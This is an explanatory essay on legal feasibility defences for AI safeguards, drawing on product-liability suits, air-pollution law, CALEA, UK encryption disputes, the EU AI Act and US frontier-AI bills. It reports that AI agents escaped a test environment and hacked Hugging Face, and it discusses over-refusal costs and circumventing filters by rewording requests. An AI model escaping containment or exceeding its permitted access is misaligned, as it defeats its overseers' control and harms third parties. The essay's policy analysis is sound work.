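Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters in the company's app, Character.AI. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the suit to proceed. She ruled that the app could be a product and that the claims could rest on defects in its design but not on the content of its expression, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

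Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no adequate way to report problems and did not let them exclude indecent content. The company could hardly call the same app with those features added a different product. Her complaint that the characters seemed too human is more difficult. The company could say that it had designed the app for role-play, and that characters constantly reminding users they were software would ruin it. A court following *Evans* might ask whether the change would spoil the app for an adult who knew what it was, rather than for a teenager who had become dependent on it.

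No jury considered this, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. By then, the company had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. Federal evidence rules normally prevent a claimant from using a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective. But a court may admit evidence of the improvement if the company disputes that it was feasible, so a weak claim of infeasibility can end up helping the claimant.

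Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him. They asked for age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm methods, and refusals that users could not get around. In their complaint, they noted that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material. This is good evidence that OpenAI could build firm refusals, but weaker evidence that a model can reliably tell a dangerous conversation from one about grief or prevention. In its response, filed that November, OpenAI blamed misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms.

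California law gives the Raines an advantage. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Feasible alternatives and their drawbacks are part of that balance. OpenAI would therefore need evidence that the proposed safeguards would damage the product. Automatically ending some conversations would probably annoy some users and cut off a few who needed to talk, but ChatGPT would still be recognisable as a general-purpose chatbot.

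### California's suit over testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Neither is a product defect claim, so California doesn't need to prove a reasonable alternative design.

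The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as alleging that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards and monitoring, and tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". The state's alternative is a safer way of testing the same model, so OpenAI has little room to object that the state is asking for a different product. OpenAI could still argue that a more isolated test would reveal less about how a model behaves online. It would struggle to call better isolation infeasible, because it promised "more isolated" test environments after the attack.

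OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That would not be a complete defence to a product liability claim in Massachusetts, where a design can be defective even if the whole industry uses it. The argument may carry more weight when a court decides whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable. California wants civil penalties and OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it also wants an order requiring the company to change its practices. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

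### Proposed American law and the new European rules

The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them under a new federal claim, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The senators introduced the bill in September 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026.

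The bill's design test closely follows section 2(b). The U.S. Senate bill text would require a claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks when the developer sold or distributed the system, and that leaving it out made the system not reasonably safe. According to LegisTrack's summary, the claimant might not need to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable." The National Law Review notes that a court could also infer a defect from circumstantial evidence in some cases.

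A claimant who cannot see a model's training data or internal tests would have difficulty proving that a safer alternative existed. Proof would be easiest for safeguards around the model, such as age checks, because an expert can describe those without retraining the model. If claimants proposed a differently trained model, the developer could raise both objections, arguing that nobody knew how to train it and that it would have been a different model.

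The European Union's new Product Liability Directive doesn't require proof of a safer alternative design. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning. A company can't defeat a claim just by showing that the only safer design would have been a different product. The type of product still matters, because people aren't entitled to expect a convertible to protect them like a sedan.

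Infeasibility has a limited role under the directive. A company can generally escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer that knew its model had a dangerous flaw but could not find a way to fix it would not qualify. To help claimants prove their case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence it holds. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut this presumption.

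## How the tests carry over to software

A regulator applying the best available control technology (BACT) test to an AI system would first have to decide what corresponds to the power plant. It could be the model's weights, the service that runs them, the data centre or the chip, and this choice often determines the outcome.

### What counts as the source

Suppose the regulator wants a filter that blocks requests for help with making a dangerous virus. If the source is the deployed service, the filter is an ordinary addition, like a scrubber on a smokestack, because it can screen each request before it reaches the model. If the source is the weights, the developer can object that anyone who downloads them can run them without a filter. If the source is a data centre that rents out computers, its operator may have no right to read customers' requests. If the source is a chip, it only does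 arithmetic and cannot detect what a request is about.

The order is different for other safeguards. A chip or a data centre can measure how much computing a customer uses, but a file of model weights cannot.

Under American air pollution law, EPA's regulations treat several activities as one source if they belong to the same industrial group, sit on adjoining land and have the same owner or operator. Control carries over well to software, though adjoining land means little there. One company may train a model, a second may run it and a third may have designed the chips. If the law required each to provide the safeguards within its control, the developer couldn't use the chip's limits as an excuse. Open-weight models are harder because the developer gave up control on purpose. For those, the regulator could consider what the developer controlled before publishing the weights, including the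 decision to publish them.

### Availability, fit and cost

The other terms also have rough counterparts, each with a weakness.

| Air pollution term | Possible counterpart in AI | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available | A rival laboratory uses the safeguard | The rival may keep it secret |
| Applicable | It is compatible with the model's architecture and use | Results from one model may not hold for another |
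| Tons removed | Harmful requests blocked in a test | Real attackers may try something else |
| Cost | Delay, extra computing and wrongly refused requests | Users bear much of it, and it has no normal price |

A power company can easily find out which scrubbers are available because manufacturers advertise them. An AI laboratory that has built a good filter may keep it to itself, so its success proves that such a filter can exist but not that a competitor can obtain one. A fair rule would presume that a safeguard is feasible once a rival has used it at scale, but let the developer rebut that presumption by showing that it lacked something the rival had, such as training data.

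Engineers would decide whether an AI safeguard is applicable by comparing the models' inputs, outputs and inner workings instead of exhaust gases. A filter that works well on short English conversations may fail on an agent (a model that takes actions such as running code) that spends hours working through thousands of files.

Latency, the delay before a user gets an answer, matters more for some products than others. A half-second delay is trivial in a written chat but irritating in a spoken one. Extra computing is easier to price than latency because the developer already pays for computing by the hour.

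Wrongly refused requests are the hardest drawback of a safeguard to judge. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Filter A blocks 900 of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 10,000 harmless ones. Filter B blocks 950 and wrongly refuses 50,000. On average, B refuses about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one it blocks, compared with 11 for A. But a developer who dislikes B will point out that switching from A to B blocks only 50 more harmful requests and wrongly refuses 40,000 more harmless ones, or 800 for each additional harmful request blocked.

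Regulators have no standard number of wrong refusals to compare this with, and any such number would have to depend on the harm being prevented. For example, 800 refusals of harmless requests would be very few if they prevented an epidemic, but too many if they only prevented one insult.

### How the developer describes its purpose

A developer that calls its product "a general assistant" can rule out very few safeguards on the grounds that they would turn it into a different product. It would still be a general assistant if it had a filter, a monitoring layer and a shutdown control, and if it refused to discuss dangerous viruses. The developer might reasonably object to a safeguard that removed all of the product's knowledge of biology.

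A developer that defines its product as "an assistant that never refuses" can't use filters or training that make the model decline requests. It could still check customers' identities, limit how fast each one can use the service, keep records that investigators could consult later, and shut the model down.

Defining the product as "a model anyone can modify" excludes safeguards that depend on the developer keeping control, such as a compulsory filter or a remote shutdown. But the developer could still remove dangerous material from the training data or test the model before releasing it.

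All three descriptions could be true of the same model. The *Prairie State* inquiry, into whether an applicant has reasons for its design that are independent of the permit, helps to distinguish them. "Never refuses" mostly describes the absence of a safeguard. The developer would need to show that refusals prevented its customers from doing their work, and a filter with narrower limits might satisfy those customers. There are better independent reasons for openness. Researchers can study an open-weight model, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Those reasons justify considering openness part of the design, but they don't show that every model should be open no matter how dangerous it is.

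### Where software differs

A power company has to buy a new scrubber for every plant, but a developer that has written a filter can copy it, along with any flaws, to another service for almost nothing. The developer still pays for computing each time the filter runs, so the ease of copying weakens claims about installation costs but largely doesn't affect claims about running costs.

Air permits are issued before construction, and a plant may then run for decades, whereas AI products can change every week. A developer that constantly redesigns its product for commercial reasons is less convincing when it says one more change would destroy the design. But frequent updates also make the regulator's job harder, because a safeguard it approved in March may not suit the model customers are using in June. The regulator would need to decide which updates require a new review, much as air law distinguishes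 routine repairs from major modifications.

The developer also holds most of the evidence. An independent engineer can estimate how well a scrubber will work from chemistry and published data, but AI developers often keep internal the tests that show how a model behaves with and without a safeguard. This strengthens the case for making the developer prove infeasibility. An English court took a similar approach in October 2026, when Meta, X and TikTok challenged demands for information from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. According to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026), the companies pointed to heavy compliance costs but did not show how much the new demands added to the burden of their existing duties. The court would not accept general claims about cost without that comparison.

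A developer's claim that an ability can't be cleanly removed is more credible for a trained model than for ordinary software. Programmers write each part of ordinary software to do a particular job and can usually find it again. A model's abilities are spread across billions of parameters, and no separate file contains its knowledge of viruses. Developers can train a model to refuse questions about viruses, but the knowledge may remain, and further training may expose it. Retraining the model from the beginning without the dangerous material is possible but expensive.

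### Taking the browser out of Windows

In the 1990s Microsoft required computer manufacturers that licensed Windows to also take its web browser, Internet Explorer. A 1995 antitrust settlement prohibited it from tying other products to Windows but allowed it to develop "integrated products". In December 1997 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to stop requiring the browser. Microsoft interpreted the order as covering every file that came with the browser, and offered manufacturers a version of Windows that would not start without those files. The feasibility of removing the browser depended on whether "Internet Explorer" meant the files or the ability to browse the web.

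The D.C. Circuit reversed Jackson's order in June 1998, partly because Microsoft had not received proper notice of it. Judge Williams (1998) also doubted that courts were competent to evaluate software design. He considered a combination integrated if Microsoft could plausibly claim that it offered some advantage over letting buyers combine the products themselves, whether or not that advantage outweighed the drawbacks. Judge Wald, who dissented in part, wanted courts to weigh the benefits of integration against the evidence that browsers and operating systems were separate products.

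By then the government had started a broader antitrust case. Microsoft described including the browser in Windows 98 as a "design decision" that met its customers' needs. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote a program that removed web browsing from Windows. He testified for the U.S. Department of Justice that this need not endanger its other functions. Microsoft replied that he had only hidden the browser, since most of its code was still there. Felten had left that code because other parts of Windows used it. Jackson accepted the demonstration in 1999 and found that Microsoft could easily have offered Windows without browsing.

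On appeal, in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), seven D.C. Circuit judges unanimously held Microsoft liable for two design choices. Microsoft had left Internet Explorer off the list of programs that users could remove, and had mixed browser and operating system code in the same files, so that deleting those files would cripple Windows. It claimed that integration had general benefits but gave no specific reason for either choice.

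Microsoft escaped liability for a third choice because it had a reason for it. Windows sometimes opened Internet Explorer even for users who had chosen another browser. Microsoft explained that functions such as the help system needed features that the rival browser Netscape Navigator lacked, and the government had not rebutted this. The court also sent back a separate claim, that Microsoft had illegally tied the browser to Windows, for a fuller weighing of benefits and harms. The government then dropped that claim, as the Cato Institute had predicted.

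Massachusetts still wanted Microsoft to take the browser code out of Windows. In 2004 Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg upheld a milder remedy, which let manufacturers and users remove visible access to the browser but left the code in place. Removing the code could have broken other companies' programs that relied on it.

Microsoft thus lost the argument that separation was impossible but largely won the argument about whether a court should order it. An AI developer in the same position would do well to give a specific technical reason for each design choice instead of praising integration in general. The 2004 remedy, which hid the browser but left its code in place, is less useful for AI. Training a model to refuse may also leave the ability in place, and someone recovering a model's ability to design a virus would be a serious problem, while a Windows user finding the hidden code was not.

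Felten could also test his program on software that anyone could buy. Outsiders cannot take a hosted model apart in the same way, so a court would need to give an expert access or order the developer to run the test.

### Wiretaps and telephone networks

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) is closer to an AI safeguard mandate because it required companies to build something into their systems. Digital networks and mobile phones were making it harder for police to carry out court-authorised wiretaps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, carriers had to modify their equipment and services wherever this was "reasonably achievable".

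CALEA requires the capability, but under the U.S. Code it gives no law enforcement agency the power to require "any specific design" of equipment, services or systems. Industry bodies can write technical standards, and a carrier that follows them has a "safe harbor", meaning it counts as complying. The FCC (1999), the federal communications regulator, described one such standard for landline and mobile networks. Anyone who thinks a standard is deficient can petition the FCC to change it.

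A carrier could also petition the FCC for a ruling that compliance was not reasonably achievable for particular equipment. Under the U.S. Code, the FCC has a year to decide whether compliance would cause "significant difficulty or expense" for the carrier or its users. The FCC must consider public safety, national security and the effect on customers' rates. Other factors include the carrier's financial resources, which carry little weight under BACT, and the effect on the "nature and cost" of the equipment or service.

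A carrier can use the word "nature" to raise something like the redefinition objection. But the objection is one factor among many, so the FCC can agree that a wiretap capability would change a service and still require it. This is better than automatically ruling out any requirement that involves redesign, because a small change to a product's nature may be worth accepting to prevent a serious harm.

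If the carrier wins, the Attorney General may offer to pay the extra cost of making compliance reasonable. If the Attorney General declines, the law treats the carrier as complying. The government therefore has to decide how much the capability is worth to it, a decision BACT does not require. This arrangement suits wiretaps better than AI safeguards because the government was asking telephone companies to help with its own investigations. An AI developer creates much of the risk that its safeguards are supposed to reduce, so taxpayers have less reason to fund them.

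CALEA also separates the agency that wants wiretaps, the FBI, from the agency that decides petitions to be excused from providing them, the FCC. The FBI still pushed for more. In *CALEA Background* (2010), the digital rights group CDT complains that the FBI used a law meant to preserve its capabilities to expand them, for example by turning mobile phones into tracking devices. A ban on dictating design offers limited protection if the agency can describe the required result so precisely that only one design will achieve it.

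The FCC later applied CALEA to broadband providers and to internet telephone services connected to the ordinary telephone network, though these services hardly existed in 1994. It reasoned that they replaced a substantial part of what the old telephone network did, so a company could not escape the law simply because it carried calls by a different technology. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006) set out how these companies should comply.

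### Encrypted messages and technical feasibility

Under CALEA, a carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. A carrier can therefore design a service whose messages it cannot read. Britain has not decided whether companies should be free to do the same.

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys, so the company that carries the messages can't read them. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom issue a notice that requires a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. On an encrypted service, the technology would have to check a message on the user's phone before encryption, or the company would have to weaken or remove the encryption.

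ITPro's *The state of end-to-end encryption in the UK* reported that the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, admitted as the bill went through Parliament that suitable tools did not yet exist. Stephen Parkinson, another minister, assured the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where it was "technically feasible", according to Computer Weekly's *UK minister fails to reassure tech companies over encryption risk*. A minister's assurance is a weak protection, since British courts normally consult such statements only when a statute is unclear. ITPro's *Online Safety Act slammed by rights groups as bill gains royal assent* pointed out that companies could still have to use their "best efforts" to develop scanning technology. That part of the scheme is technology-forcing, so the lack of an existing tool does not excuse a company from it.

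The assurance also doesn't specify which parts of a service must stay unchanged. Under its draft guidance, Ofcom would consider how a service is configured when judging feasibility. Shurson, Keenan and O Floinn, three academics who responded to the draft, asked Ofcom to state clearly that it would not require an encrypted service to remove or weaken its encryption. On their reading, the encryption is part of the source. If Ofcom could instead require a different configuration, almost any service could comply by giving up encryption, so the "technically feasible" condition would protect very little.

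Their reading has the awkward result that a company that can read its users' messages may have to scan them, while one that encrypts them avoids that duty, much as the plant beside its coal mine avoided considering cleaner coal. But encryption has a strong independent purpose, because it protects ordinary users from thieves and hostile governments. Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that the notices would end access to end-to-end encrypted messaging in the UK. This argument resembles the fundamental alteration defence in accessibility law, although the group bases its case on human rights.

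Scanning messages on the phone is a harder case. The messages would still travel encrypted, so a government could say that the service was unchanged. The service's users would reply that they wanted privacy, which software that reports on their messages defeats even if the encryption works. Whether scanning changes the service again depends on whether its purpose is to encrypt messages or to keep them private.

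The government was later asked about notices requiring technology that did not exist or did not work properly. Baroness Lloyd (2025) replied, in a written answer to Parliament headed *Internet*, that the technology must first be accredited as meeting minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom had consulted on those standards but had not published its conclusions by June 2026.

### Apple's withdrawal

Apple's dispute with the British government arose under a different law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It lets a minister give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires the company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The minister must consider technical feasibility and cost before giving one.

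Apple normally holds the keys to the data customers store in iCloud, its online storage service. An optional feature called Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to most of that data on the customer's devices, so Apple can't read it even under a court order. In February 2025, after reports that the British government had demanded access, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. Existing users there could still use it in November 2026, but *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, reports that they will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts.

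The government refused for almost two years to confirm that it had given Apple a notice, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed it on 19 November 2026. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) were considering Apple's second claim, which it brought in July after the tribunal dismissed its first because circumstances had changed. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and a hearing on that question should take place in the first half of 2027.

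Apple disputes whether the government can use the Act to regulate the security services that a company offers. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes the government's reply that Apple had helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The government has a point if the product at issue is iCloud, since the standard version already gives Apple the keys. But if the product is Advanced Data Protection, the demand removes the feature's reason for existing. Both sides can therefore describe the technology accurately and still disagree about what the product is.

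The withdrawal also shows how easily a software company can avoid a redesign. Apple could turn off one feature in one country and keep offering it elsewhere, whereas a power company that abandons a half-built plant loses much of what it has spent. *Martin* suggests that the withdrawal amounted to compliance, but outsiders can't check because the notice's contents remain secret. An AI developer could similarly withdraw a model from a country instead of adding a safeguard. That would reduce the risk from customers there, but not the risk of an attack from abroad.

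### The case against the analogy

An engineer can put a probe in a smokestack and measure how much nitrogen oxide a control removes. A developer can count how many test requests a filter blocks, but the test contains only attacks that somebody thought of. Unlike pollutants, people look for ways around the controls. If each reworded request has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tries 50 times has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that blocks 95 percent of these requests may therefore stop casual users but hardly delay a determined one.

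This undermines both BACT's ranking of controls and its cost comparisons. The most serious AI risks, such as help with a biological weapon, may have no past cases from which to estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents. AI regulators could prescribe equipment or a work practice instead, as an air permit can for a coal pile, but most of their rules would then become design standards.

Pollution law also requires a plant that is excused from one control to keep pollution in the surrounding air below fixed limits. There is no agreed limit on the total risk from AI, so excusing a developer from a safeguard may leave the public with nothing in its place. The damage from air pollution usually builds up over time, which gives a regulator the chance to correct a mistake, but a developer can't recall open weights after people have copied them.

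These are good reasons not to apply the tests' calculations to software, but regulators can still use much of the procedure. They can require the developer to document its claim, refuse to treat expense as proof of impossibility, and ask whether a design has a purpose other than avoiding the rule. The courts in the Microsoft case demanded specific reasons for design choices without relying on such calculations.

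The redefinition doctrine is harder to justify for AI. An air permit office has no mandate to choose a region's source of power, but a legislature could give an AI safety regulator the job of deciding which designs are too dangerous to release. Such a regulator would have much less reason to take the developer's design as fixed.

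## Feasibility clauses in AI law

Legislatures have so far given AI regulators only parts of that job, and several AI laws let a developer argue about what is feasible. Most phrases such as "technically feasible" qualify only one part of a duty, and the developer still has to comply with the rest.

### What applies in Europe in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but its duties start at different times. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some duties and added others. In December 2026 the position is as follows:

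- Companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems placed on the market from that date, and older systems have until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).
- Two new bans begin on 2 December. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent.
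- Duties on developers of general-purpose models already apply, except to models that were on the market before August 2025, which have until August 2027.
- Most duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for systems in products such as medical devices.

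According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, compliance was harder than expected partly because technical standards were prepared late. This resembles the car makers' successful complaint about the crash-test dummy, because the method for proving that a system was safe was unfinished, whether or not companies could make their systems safe.

### Reducing risk through design

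Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its tests show that the software underrates people who have taken time off work. If the company can't fix this by redesigning or retraining the system, the feasibility wording excuses it from doing so. It must still add suitable controls, such as a human review of low rankings, and tell employers about the weakness. The company can't lawfully sell the system unless the risk that remains after these measures is acceptable.

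The feasibility wording in Article 9(5) doesn't mention cost. But Article 9(3) gives providers a broader ground for objection, because it limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. A provider could argue that nobody can reasonably mitigate a particular risk, so Article 9 doesn't cover it. A court should be reluctant to agree, because the requirement of acceptable risk would then not apply to the risks that are hardest to mitigate.

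Article 8 also leaves some room for a redefinition objection, because it ties compliance to the system's intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and advertising. The company could say that employers buy its software to get a ranking, so a safeguard that hid the ranking would defeat the purpose. It couldn't avoid the requirements by describing the purpose very narrowly, because it must also deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse.

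The provider judges all this first. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, no outside body checks that judgment before sale, though a national authority can do so later. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending articles, shows that the Omnibus did not change Article 9 itself. The European Commission may exempt some products from parts of Article 9, but only where other EU law protects people at least as well.

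### Marking generated content

Article 50(2) requires a provider to ensure that its system's output carries a machine-readable mark and that others can detect the output as artificial. It also requires the marking method to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The feasibility wording applies only to the second requirement, so a provider can use it to defend a weak mark but will struggle to justify leaving output unmarked.

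A developer can mark text by making a model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that software can later detect. A one-line reply contains too few words for the pattern to show, and paraphrasing a longer one may remove it. A provider could fairly say that a robust mark is infeasible for very short replies, but it would have a weaker argument for leaving long articles unmarked.

Unlike Article 9(5), this clause expressly considers the cost of implementation, along with the limits of each type of content and the generally acknowledged state of the art. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission has published guidelines and that a voluntary code on marking is available. Both should make it easier to tell whether a provider has fallen behind its competitors.

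The redefinition objection appears as an exclusion from the duty, which doesn't apply to the extent that a system assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input. A spelling corrector clearly qualifies. A company whose "writing assistant" turns three notes into a finished essay may also describe that as editing, but an authority can examine the output to test the claim.

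### A ban that depends on safeguards

The two new bans contain their own feasibility test. A system whose intended purpose is to generate the forbidden material is banned even if it has safeguards. A company that said a filter would defeat its product's purpose would therefore be admitting a violation.

The bans cover other image generators only if two conditions are met. The forbidden output must be a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system must lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and other safeguards to reliably prevent it. Because the measures must be adequate as well as reasonable, a provider that takes every reasonable measure may still not meet the standard. If no adequate safeguard exists for its system, the natural reading is that the provider may not sell it.

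A recital in the European Union regulation, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, is somewhat less strict. It treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The measures must also be reasonable "for the specific AI system", which gives a provider a reason to bring up the system's design.

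The recital makes a limited allowance for open-source releases. A provider must respond when someone circumvents its safeguards, but which responses are reasonable depends partly on whether the release was open source. A developer criticized for not recalling copies of its weights could therefore answer that it has no way to do so. Before release, however, it must still make its safeguards able to withstand foreseeable circumvention. A filter that any user can switch off by deleting a line of code would probably not meet that requirement.

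### The code for general-purpose models

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They can use the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

Under that chapter, a developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, explains them, and goes ahead only if the model meets them. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards or, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. The code has no general exemption for safeguards that nobody can build. The developer has the most leeway when it decides how much risk is acceptable, although the Commission's AI Office can challenge that decision.

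The chapter also requires safeguards that suit the way the developer releases the model and withstand attacks such as further training by a hostile user. An open-weight developer can cite its release strategy to explain why it has no server-side filter. But the same requirement can count against the developer, because the model's refusals may not survive further training. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the developer has to change its release strategy.

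### California's rule on disclosures

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the start of its main duties to 2 August 2026. A company must offer users a visible label and put a hidden disclosure in the content. Both must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, "to the extent it is technically feasible".

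The hidden disclosure must also identify the company, the system, and the date and time, but only so far as this is "technically feasible and reasonable". The rule on permanence omits "reasonable", so a court might conclude that expense matters when deciding what the disclosure must contain but not how permanent it must be. The duty to offer a free detection tool has no feasibility wording. The California Act also does not cover text, the medium in which marking is hardest.

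No agency decides in advance what is feasible. The state's Attorney General or a local government lawyer can sue for $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and a court then has to decide whether the company could have done better. The Act doesn't specify whether "feasible" means feasible for the company being sued or for the best company in the industry. A small firm sued over a fragile watermark would argue for the first reading, and the state would argue for the second by citing a competitor's watermark that survives cropping.

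A redefinition objection would have little basis in the Act, which exempts products that offer only films, games and similar material that users did not create, but has no general exception for design. A company that licenses its generator to others must require them to keep the disclosure feature, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. Revoking a licence to published weights would satisfy this requirement, even though it doesn't delete anyone's copy.

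### Laws built on the developer's own framework

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 deal with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. All three rely mainly on a safety framework that the developer writes and publishes. The Illinois law adds independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

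Developers will seldom need to plead infeasibility under these laws, because a developer that thinks a safeguard is impossible can leave it out of its framework. Under SB 53 a large developer must follow its framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But it can change the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, a developer that promised to block 99 percent of requests for help with weapons could lower the figure to 90 if it found that it could manage no more. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its framework has no reason to assess whether the framework was strict enough.

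New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of RAISE, which would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer charged under that rule would have wanted to prove that no better safeguard existed, and a court would have had to decide whether the lack of one made the risk reasonable. Later amendments removed the prohibition, so that question no longer arises under the act.

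Supporters of independent verification still see some value in these laws. One supporter's Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, calls the laws progress. Published frameworks can also show which safeguards a developer's competitors already use. But ARI complains that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its commitments over the past two years. A law that lets developers revise their promises does little to prevent this.

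### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would have outsiders judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are good enough. In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require some AI companies to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier would report at least every six months and would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

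That measure is very different from the BACT test. Suppose a model's anticipated benefits are worth $50 billion and it has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes, even if a cheap filter would halve the risk. BACT would normally require the filter. If the chance were 10 percent, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the model would fail, even if nobody knew how to make it safer. The bill doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, and a verifier might reasonably give mass deaths extra weight, but infeasibility is no defence on either calculation.

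The verifier could weigh a redefinition objection according to how much the safeguard would reduce the model's usefulness, and therefore its anticipated benefits. The weakness is that forecasts of those benefits will come largely from the developer, which has an incentive to be optimistic.

A developer that considered a recommended safeguard impossible could say so in the written response it must give the verifier within 14 days. The verifier would then have a week to assess whether the developer's plans were adequate, and the Commerce Department would receive its opinion. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failures such as not hiring a verifier or refusing it access. It lists no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, though Commerce's regulations could require some corrections.

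In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce would have a stronger power to suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill states that the Secretary could do this even if no fix existed, so a developer that proved its model could not be made safe would strengthen the case for suspension. The developer would also find it hard to escape the order by claiming to have built a different model. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would cover fine-tuned and merged versions of the suspended model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

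Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods in ways that a test written into statute cannot. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation adds that developers won't want a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. That may be true, but a developer that wants a safeguard found infeasible will also prefer a verifier likely to agree. Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe, but those models would already be in use.

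King admits to gaps. A company could spend far more than $10 billion before earning any revenue and escape the strictest tier. The department could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

### Binding minimum standards

ARI wants the government to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, partly because there is no healthy market in private verifiers. Under its blueprint, the regulator that sets the minimum standards would also examine whether developers meet them. Private verifiers might later help check whether a developer follows its framework, but they would never make the final decision on whether the framework is adequate.

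The blueprint's standards could go further than BACT. Proven feasibility "informs the floor but does not cap it", so the regulator could require more than any developer had yet achieved. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop further development or release until they resolved the dispute. A power company is used to waiting for a permit before it starts building. An AI developer that has to stop partway through would lose time to its competitors, so it would have a strong incentive to accept a doubtful requirement.

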